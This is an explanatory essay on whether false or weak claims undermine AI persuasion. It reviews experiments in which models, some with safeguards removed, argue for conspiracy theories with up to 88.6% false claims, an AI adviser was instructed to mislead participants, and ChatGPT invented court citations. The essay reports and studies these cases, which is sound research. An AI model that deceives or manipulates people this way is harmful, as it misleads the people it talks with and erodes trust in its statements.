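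To estimate how persuasive an AI could be with everything in its favour, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted which combinations of model, prompt and training would work best, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
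| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 0.9 false claims in an average conversation and 6.6 in each of the most persuasive ones. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained about seven times as many false claims as the average one, and their persuasive effect was 69% larger.

An agent with a similar error rate would almost never complete a long all-or-nothing task. If it had to get 22 steps right, with a 70% chance of getting each one right and no way to fix mistakes, it would succeed about 0.04% of the time, or once in roughly 2,500 attempts. Under the additive model, a message loses 30% of its effect if 30% of its claims are worthless and all its claims would otherwise count equally.

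This is only an illustration, because a false claim can still persuade. Nobody counted the claims that had no effect on readers or put them off.

### How far to trust the 0.30 points

The figure of 0.30 points per claim describes a correlation across persuasion strategies, so adding one more fact to a given message might have a larger or smaller effect. The researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the claims, and a prompt that asks for facts changes more than the number of claims. It might also make the model sound more confident or stick closer to the subject. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

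The slope also doesn't account for most of the persuasion. At 0.30 points each, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation would add 1.7 points, leaving 7.7 of the 9.4 points unexplained. Either the first few claims count for much more than later ones, or a lot of the effect comes from something other than checkable claims. The slope better explains the differences in persuasiveness between conversations. The most persuasive conversations had 16.5 more claims than average, which at the same rate would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all their conditions, and 75% among only the models that AI companies had trained themselves.

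### Do false claims help?

The most persuasive conditions had the highest share of false claims, but the data don't support the conclusion that lying works. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of accurate claims still roughly doubled, from fewer than eight to more than fifteen, so people heard more true reasons to agree.

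Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy itself affects persuasion. When they told Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model, to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. This test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also checked whether conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive when the total number of claims was held constant, and found no sign of this in any of their three studies.

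Because that second check holds the total number of claims fixed, each additional false claim replaces a true one. The result therefore suggests that a false claim persuades no better than a true one. False claims may still help persuade readers, since the result would look the same if readers found both kinds equally convincing. The study shows that a message can contain false claims and still persuade, but it doesn't show that their being false makes the message more persuasive.

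Accuracy can also improve while persuasiveness hardly changes. When the researchers trained open models to imitate conversations that had worked well, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, compares the models' inaccuracy to bullshit in the technical sense, where a speaker chooses what to say by how it sounds, regardless of whether it is true. On that view, false claims are a by-product of trying to find more to say.

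If so, a model that knows more, or looks things up, might make just as many claims and get them right. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used a newer model that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. That is only one model, but its results show that messages can contain many checkable claims without a high error rate.

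False claims do seem to help in at least one kind of case. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which a model argued for or against conspiracy theories. Telling the model to use only true claims made it much worse at increasing people's belief, even when it agreed to argue for the conspiracy. It still had some effect, apparently by picking out suggestive facts and omitting their context. A model arguing for insulating houses loses little by giving up false claims because it has plenty of true ones to use, whereas there are fewer true claims that support a conspiracy theory.

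That experiment also shows a limit of counting false claims. A message with twenty claims, all true, would get a perfect accuracy score but could still lead the reader to a false conclusion.

### An AI that writes as slowly as a person

The experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026 (revised and retitled by November) come closer to changing the number of claims directly. After competitive debaters lost to the AI, 43 of them returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them which of their earlier conversations had changed people's minds and what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

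The researchers then slowed the AI's replies and shortened its messages. It took about 92 seconds to reply instead of less than one, and its messages averaged 55 words instead of 294, which brought them close to the debaters' usual length. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Slowing the AI down also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain why the slower AI was less persuasive.

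Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims contributed to the effect. But 13 averages is a small sample, and the groups differed in many other ways.

For this analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount and the thirtieth claim adds much less than the third. If the number of claims were the only reason the slower AI did 4.2 points worse, each doubling would add about 2.6 points. At that rate, if three in ten of the full-speed AI's 37 claims were worthless, it would have about 26 left and would lose only about 1.3 of its roughly 14 points. With diminishing returns, bad claims weaken a long message even less than the simple additive model predicts.

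One comparison doesn't fit this account well. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slower AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. At 2.6 points per doubling, it should have beaten the debaters by more than three points. When the researchers included the slower AI in their model, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance. The debaters' claims may have been more persuasive individually, or the delays may have hurt the AI in some way unrelated to claims. Either way, the tie is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on speed and length, but weaker evidence that it depended on the number of claims.

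Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade more, and say their data can't distinguish between them. The damage a bad claim does would depend on which is right:

- Every claim may add a little, as in the formula above. A claim that the reader doesn't believe then costs the message that claim's own small contribution.
- With more claims, the reader may be more likely to come across the one argument that would move her. If each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument, a message with 22 claims has a 68% chance of including at least one. If seven of the claims are duds, the chance falls to 54%. This resembles a machine with its parts in parallel.
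- The reader may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A false claim then counts as much as any other until she notices it.

On none of these accounts is a single bad claim enough to spoil the case.

### Donations and lasting effects

The same paper tested whether the AI's advantage extended from survey answers to donations. People talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more, making the AI more than three times as effective.

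This is better evidence about persuasion than about false claims, because the researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve but didn't test whether more facts, or more false ones, changed how much people gave. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion tactics in the survey. The two biggest differences were in getting people to make a specific plan to give and getting them to build up from small commitments. Giving facts about the donation's impact came third. The paper also cites earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So the claims that change people's opinion of a policy may not be what gets them to give money to support it.

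Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Five to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

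### What conversation adds

Conversations in the 2025 experiments moved people about three points further than static messages did, or slightly more. At 0.30 points per claim, claims alone would explain that gap only if the conversations contained 10 to 12 more claims than the messages. The average conversation in those experiments contained only 5.6. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models in this comparison, may well have made more claims than average. But unless they made far more, something else about the conversations was persuasive, such as the chance to answer a reader's particular objection.

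A false claim can't directly remove any part of the persuasive effect that doesn't come from claims. This favours the conversation over the leaflet, although a reader who can ask where a figure came from is more likely to find out that it is wrong.

### Whether weak arguments weaken strong ones

Early psychology experiments mostly found that adding arguments makes a message more persuasive. In a mock-trial experiment described by the Rotman School of Management, people thought a defendant more likely to be guilty when the prosecution made seven arguments than when it made four or one. More arguments also helped the defence. In another experiment, published by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1984, students read an editorial that gave either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Among students with little at stake, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even when the arguments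 were weak.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain this by a rule of thumb that longer messages are stronger. Readers who rely on this rule don't look closely at the arguments, so they often miss the bad ones. If they are right, some of AI's persuasive effect comes from the sheer number of claims, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that AI persuades by informing people.

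But a good deal of research has also found that weak arguments make a case less convincing, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*. According to the Smith School of Business' *Art of persuasion*, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley introduced the term in 1981, after finding that people judged someone less extremely when they had irrelevant as well as relevant information.

The usual explanation is that people average the strength of the arguments they read instead of adding it up. Suppose a message has one argument with a strength of 8 and three with a strength of 2. The total is 14, which is higher than the 8 of the strong argument alone, but the average is 3.5. If readers averaged, every argument weaker than the best one would hurt, even if it were true. The insulation message would then be more persuasive with only its strongest argument.

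Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, found this kind of dilution in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, people heard either a real 78-second advertisement for an antidepressant or the same advertisement without the three seconds that listed three minor side effects. People who heard the full list thought the drug's side effects were *less* severe overall. In another experiment, the dilution went away when the serious side effects appeared in large red type, as expected if people give more weight to items that stand out. The effect was fairly small, at about 0.29 standard deviations, and the extra items changed how severe the side effects seemed without directly making the drugs more attractive.

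Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested dilution with arguments much closer to the insulation example. In their first experiment, a local politician wanted to renovate a cultural centre, and his strong argument was that new heating and insulated walls would save energy and cut pollution. Some people read only that. Others also read that the hall would get another window, the foyer would get softer lighting and someone would replace the broken terrace tiles. Three more experiments used other topics. The scores are people's support for each proposal on a five-point scale:

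| Proposal | Arguments added | Strong argument alone | With the added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | Three, intended to be weak | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway | Three weak | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | Four weak | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Having an annual health check | Three weak | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Having an annual health check | Three moderate | 3.56 | 4.07 |

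Obermaier and Koch conclude that moderately strong arguments add to a case and clearly weak ones subtract from it. They think the cultural centre is an exception because people didn't find its "weak" arguments very weak. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but the health check experiment tested it directly and supported it.

Neither simple model fits these results. If people only added, the free cholesterol video offered with the health check should have done no harm. If they only averaged, the moderate arguments should have lowered support too, since people rated them well below the strong one. In the formula at the start of this section, some of the a's are negative, but only for quite bad arguments.

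Even this account may be too simple. The groups had 36 to 62 people each, many of them students. They had little reason to care about the topics, and the weak arguments always came first. *When Less is More*, a preprint on legal reasoning and AI regulation, found some dilution in its first study but failed to replicate it in its second. In a third study, a weak argument made the case less persuasive when it went against what people already believed.

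Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, offer a different reason why weak arguments can backfire. If you expect someone to try to persuade you and to use their best evidence, a weak argument suggests that they have nothing better. Their model predicts that weak evidence will backfire only when listeners have both expectations, and it fitted their experimental results better than the alternatives did. This would explain why one poor argument by itself does so much damage. It also gives some reason to expect less damage in a message with twenty claims, where the reader has already seen better evidence than the worst claim.

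In the AI experiments, the prompts that produced the most claims were among the most persuasive, so any dilution can't have been large enough to cancel the benefit of saying more. Some dilution may still have made the messages less persuasive. A model that made the same 15 good claims without the seven worst ones might have done better, but nobody has tested this by removing claims from the same conversation.

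A weak argument also differs from a false one. The cultural centre's extra window was a weak argument because people didn't much care about it, though nobody doubted that the centre would get it. An invented figure, such as a very short payback time, can be the strongest argument in a message. The dilution experiments are therefore better evidence about padding than about falsehood. In the insulation message, the clumsy, repetitive paragraph may well do more harm than the false payback time, at least until the reader looks the figure up.

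## When readers forgive errors and when they do not

Readers can seem to forgive a mistake in a persuasive message in three ways. The reader of the insulation message may work out what the writer meant by a garbled sentence. She may fail to notice that the payback time is false. Or she may notice and still find the other nineteen claims persuasive, which is the only real forgiveness of the three. The distinction matters because different conditions would prevent each response. A fact-check would expose the false payback time, for example, but would not change how she reads a sentence with a missing word.

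### Repairing a garbled sentence

Suppose the message says "the council gave the grant the homeowner". Taken literally, this means the grant received a homeowner, but most readers will assume the writer left out "to". Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) studied sentences like this in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, including "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which people often take to mean that the daughter received the candle.

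Their explanation is that readers treat language as a *noisy channel*. The words on the page may be a damaged version of what the writer intended, so the reader weighs how likely anyone is to mean something against how easily a slip could have produced those words. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* writes this as Bayes' rule:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(seen | intended) × P(intended)

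Suppose one writer in a thousand would mean that a grant received a homeowner, and one in a hundred of those who mean that a homeowner received a grant would leave out the "to". The ordinary meaning is then about ten times as likely as the literal one, so the reader can be about 91% sure that a "to" is missing. If the leaflet is full of typing errors, and she thinks its writer drops one "to" in twenty, she can be 98% sure. But if the writer has already made several odd statements and meant them, she might raise the chance of a literal meaning from one in a thousand to one in fifty. If she still thinks the writer drops only one "to" in a hundred, her confidence that one is missing falls to about a third.

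According to *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, Gibson and colleagues' theory predicts that people will repair sentences more often when there is more noise and less often when strange meanings are more likely. Readers also seem to know which errors are common. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* studied sentences such as "The gift for the children are under the bed", where the reader has to decide whether the writer got a noun or the verb wrong.

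The philosopher Paul Grice gave a more general reason for reading charitably in his cooperative principle, published in 1975. He argued that people in conversation normally expect each other to be truthful, relevant and informative. If a remark seems to break these expectations, the listener looks for a meaning that would satisfy them. This helps writers who are wrong as well as those who are clumsy, because a reader who assumes good faith has little reason to check the payback time.

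When a reader corrects a mistake in a persuasive message, the mistake does the persuader almost no harm, since the reader still gets the intended meaning. An airline's booking system does not correct mistakes this way. If an agent requests a flight on the 14th, the system books that date, even if the rest of the itinerary points to the 13th.

Readers can think less of a writer even when they can easily correct the writer's mistakes. In a 2016 experiment, the linguists Julie Boland and Robin Queen had people read emails answering an advertisement for a housemate. Readers rated the writers less favourably when the emails contained typing errors such as "teh", or mix-ups such as "to" for "too". How much the errors bothered readers varied with their personality, but age and education made no difference. The readers were judging a possible housemate, though, and a writer who seems careless can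 still make a convincing argument.

Language models rarely misspell anything, so readers seldom hold spelling errors against them. But readers also lose a possible warning, because a model can state a false payback time in perfect English, while bad spelling in a person's leaflet may suggest that the research was careless too.

### Missing a false claim

People can misread even a short, grammatical sentence. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* explains that when people read "The dog was bitten by the man" and have to say who did what, they often answer that the dog bit the man. Fernanda Ferreira and two colleagues proposed in 2002 that readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation instead of working out every sentence in full. Researchers still disagree about whether these mistakes happen during reading or only when people answer the question afterwards.

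The best-known example of people missing a falsehood is the *Moses illusion*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although they know it was Noah's ark. Moses is similar enough to Noah to fit the story. People usually notice the error if the question names someone who has nothing in common with Noah.

A payback time of four years instead of nine is also close enough to fit the story, but the reader probably never knew the right figure, so reading more carefully wouldn't help her catch the error, although it would help with the ark. Most of the false claims in AI persuasion experiments are probably also errors that people can't catch by reading carefully, since a person can't look up a dozen facts in the middle of a conversation.

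### Arguing for conspiracy theories

People in this position can miss many false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) expands the conspiracy research described in the previous section to four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

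In the first experiment, belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these two shifts could easily be due to chance. The model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the standard version produced similar results. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

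The table shows the results when the researchers told a model to argue *for* a theory. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in the fact-check.

| Model | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
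| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised people's belief by 16 to 21 points in conversations where more than four in five claims were false. This doesn't show that making more false claims is more persuasive, since the models differ in many other ways and Claude did best with half the rate of false claims. People had also picked theories they already half believed, so they may have been unusually receptive.

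GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly didn't do as instructed. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate had a similar but weaker effect. In about 15% of conversations it no longer argued for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Its ability to argue against conspiracy theories hardly changed.

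People in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), even though more than twice as many of the claims in the arguments for the theories were false. This preference isn't reliable, because it reversed when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments. But people clearly weren't marking the AI down for each false claim.

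They were more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by less than nine points with Claude or Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations. A reader might believe the payback time but hesitate to quote it at a residents' meeting, where somebody could ask her for the source.

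### An adviser who is always wrong

In these conversations, nobody told people which claims were false until afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do find out. They call this information ground-truth feedback, a form of *outcome feedback*, which is reliable information about whether the advice was true, received after a decision.

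Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser who argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, according to the adviser's record on the first four.

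| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each question? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 psychology students, with 35 to 50 in each group. The students had been very unsure about the last question, which is partly why so many switched. Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as the one that had been right four times. With feedback, its record made it less persuasive, but 61% of people still followed it, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

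The third experiment, with 420 students in eight groups of 39 to 61, was a much harder test for the assistant. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong talked 21% of students out of the right answer, which wasn't reliably more than the 3% expected by chance.

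Without feedback, the assistant with the poor record changed the minds of 48% of students, compared with 38% for the assistant that had always been right until then. Only 97 students were in those two groups, so the gap could easily be chance and doesn't show that people preferred the bad adviser. The assistant's record made no detectable difference when nobody told the students what it was.

Feedback also led more people to accept bad advice. Among those who knew that the assistant had been right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer on its fifth piece of advice, compared with 38% of those who didn't know. So outcome feedback makes people trust an adviser less if it is usually wrong, but it may also make them more likely to accept the occasional errors of one that is usually right. If the insulation reader checks three claims and finds them true, she has more reason to believe the false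 payback time.

Half the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line giving the assistant's answer, with no argument. These hints persuaded far fewer people, 17% overall compared with 42% for conversations, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an assistant that had always been right and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may have learned only whether the assistant's answer was a good clue, without coming to trust the assistant more broadly.

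### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. It used adults recruited online instead of students, and 263 of them received advice, all with feedback. Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including questions where they had agreed with the adviser from the start. On first questions where the person and the adviser disagreed, before the adviser had any record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

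Trust in the AI therefore seems to start high and fall when it makes mistakes. With two wrong answers out of four, the AI's success rate on the last question was 55% instead of 90%. A good record hardly helped the human advisers.

The human advisers were other participants, not experts or trained persuaders, and on nearly half the questions they had to argue against the answer they had chosen. Even when defending a correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The AI did so in about 5%. Jones and colleagues suggest that poor explanations kept the humans from getting credit for being right. The humans were also much less successful with wrong answers (33%) than with right ones (65%). The AI's gap was smaller (63% to 78%) and not quite statistically significant.

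In all four experiments, the adviser's errors were whole wrong answers, which are more like a failed trip than one false claim among twenty. The AI did occasionally make smaller mistakes. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. While arguing for the right answer, the AI several times gave the height of Mount Everest at that scale as about 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. Much like the false payback time, this was a wrong figure in an otherwise sound case. But people only learned from the feedback whether the final answer was right, so it wouldn't have exposed the wrong figure.

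The participants also had no money at stake, and the five conversations took place in one session. Few people have strong feelings about billiard balls, so the participants may have yielded more easily than they would have on politics.

### Noticing an error and following the advice anyway

Some of Jones and colleagues' participants did seem to notice that the assistant was unreliable and follow it regardless. In the first experiment, people who had just had feedback on four wrong answers rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had taken its advice on the last question. In the second, where nobody had feedback, people thought the always-wrong assistant had said incorrect things more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often. (They gave these ratings at the end, so some may have formed their opinion only when asked.)

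People could also resist a false answer without becoming more suspicious. On the early questions in the third experiment, when nobody had feedback, the assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. Yet those who had been hearing false answers were no harder to persuade on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the assistant was unreliable. Among the experiments' results, this is the closest to a reader rejecting the payback time but still trusting the rest of the message.

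People's resistance depended on how confident they were. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage with people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident. Confidence was an imperfect protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong to begin with.

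Even people who had plenty of evidence of the assistant's errors couldn't tell why it made them. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them, though it had in fact been instructed to. Someone who thinks a false payback time was a careless mistake has less reason to doubt the other nineteen claims than someone who thinks it was a lie.

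### Repeated contact

People can become less forgiving of an AI as they gain experience with it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for winning them over. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

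Claude's advantage began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question. Almost all the decline came when it argued for a wrong answer, where its success fell by about 1.6 points per question. Any fall for right answers was small enough to be due to chance. The human persuaders' success didn't change. DeepSeek v3, tested in a second study, showed much the same pattern as Claude.

This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that five conversations without feedback changed nothing. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' participants knew more, so they could catch more of the errors themselves. On their own, they got 70% of the quiz right, while Jones and colleagues' participants got 49% of their questions right. The quiz was also twice as long, and people had money at stake.

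Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers went along with Claude less often after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed at least 80% sure of the right one. The rate was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These people may have known more than the others, but knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The 12-point drop matters, but a persuader that still succeeds three times in five is in a much better position than an agent that has booked the wrong flight.

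Errors may not explain all of the decline. Claude and DeepSeek repeated rhetorical patterns more than people did, and quiz takers may have learned to recognise them. Claude's frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" was associated with its success, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which sounding confident backfired once listeners learned that the speaker was wrong.

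Familiarity with AI may also make people harder to persuade. In Costello and colleagues' data, frequent users changed their beliefs less than people who rarely used AI, but the two groups probably differed in other ways too. People who said they trusted AI changed their beliefs more.

### Warnings and suspicion

A warning gives readers a reason to doubt a model before they see it make a mistake. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people that language models can sound confident when wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then discussed a political topic with a model that was trying to change their mind. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%. Telling people which side the model would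 argue for, in addition to the warning, made no detectable difference.

The 48% is the average of the percentage reductions for each topic and type of argument. In points, the warnings reduced the change by about 2.1, compared with an average change of about 8.4 without a warning, which is a reduction of about a quarter. These averages weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so "about half" may overstate what a warning does on topics where the AI is most persuasive. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

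Orchinik and Rand didn't vary how accurate the model was, so they can't tell whether the warning made people better at spotting false claims or led them to discount everything the model said. In Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins's work on weak evidence, a poor argument backfires when the listener expects the speaker to try to persuade them. If they are right, a warned reader might judge the clumsy paragraph in the insulation message more harshly.

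General suspicion can also make people ignore good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) used a chatbot that challenged people's misconceptions about political and economic issues. When people saw it as politically biased, they found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly affect trust in AI.

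Teaching people how models work may be a more selective remedy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people were less persuaded by AI after a role-playing exercise that took them through a model's training. The exercise also led them to see an *ethical* AI hotel recommendation as more truthful, which suggests they hadn't become suspicious of everything.

De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, report that people were more critical of the arguments in debates between humans and models when they knew or suspected that the other side was an AI. But knowing this isn't much protection. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 94% of those with an AI adviser correctly identified it as one, and they still followed its advice more than other people followed a human's.

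### When somebody answers back

A false claim is more likely to fail if an opponent can reply. The conspiracy experiments came closest to this in the correction at the end. After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That person's belief rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

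So exposing the false claims did more than remove what they had added. But an ordinary opponent would have a harder job, because the correction came immediately, from the people running the experiment, and the first model had no chance to defend itself. The correction also covered all the false claims at once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an opponent exposed one false claim in a message whose other nineteen claims were true.

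In a conversation, the reader can also be the opponent. Jones and colleagues asked people about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Anyone can disprove a wrong answer by doubling a number, so it is hard to keep defending one. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it admitted the right answer in 54% of conversations.

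Concessions like this are the closest thing in these experiments to the agent's wrong flight. When the AI and the participant disagreed, the AI won 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it conceded. A single move can therefore make persuasion fail, although here that move was telling the truth. AIs conceded in only 4% of their conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in the 702 conversations of the fourth experiment, but the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most trouble, including the one about sourdough.

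### Expert readers and invented court cases

Jones and colleagues found no sign that experts catch more false claims than other people. Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the questions right, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. Students who enjoyed thinking hard resisted it somewhat better. But only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and the rules forbade looking anything up. Experts at work can check a claim in a database, which may protect them more than any ability to sense that it is false.

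Lawyers can check each other's claims in this way. In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The citations would have looked real to a reader without a legal database, but Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, couldn't find them and told the court. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined two of the man's lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers questioned them.

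Lawyers in many other cases have since filed citations that an AI made up. A courtroom has all the conditions that make errors damaging. The claims are easy to check, the opponent gains by checking them, and the judge can punish whoever made them. A lawyer can be fined for one invented case even if the other nineteen in the brief are real and support its argument. But the invented cases that become public are the ones somebody looked up, so nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed.

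## How scoring and repeated attempts shape the contrast

Some of the contrast between fragile agents and robust persuaders could come from how researchers score them. Researchers usually mark an agent's work as a whole, so one bad part can fail all of it. When they study persuasion, they normally average over thousands of people, so one reader who isn't persuaded lowers the average only a little. A judge who fines a lawyer for citing one invented case is marking a persuasive text by the stricter standard usually applied to agents.

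### One performance under two rules

Suppose a job has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If it earns a tenth of the marks for each correct part, it scores 90% on average. If it passes only when all ten parts are right, it passes 35% of the time. With fifty parts, it would still average 90% with partial credit but pass only 0.5% of the time.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports both pass-or-fail and partial scores for the same runs. Its 108 computer tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by following a guide, finding the right amount among messy receipts and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. The previous version used only pass-or-fail scoring, so an agent that missed a final check scored zero, the same as one that achieved nothing. The new version compares the end result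 with an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

Each task gets a score s between 0 and 1. For n tasks, the two totals are as follows, in the definitions that *RSIAgent* (2026) gives for the same test:

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

binary score = (number of tasks with s = 1) / n

The last column of the table follows from the other two, because every finished task has a score of 1.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
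|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

These results date from June 2026. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a similar pair for its largest model, 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial.

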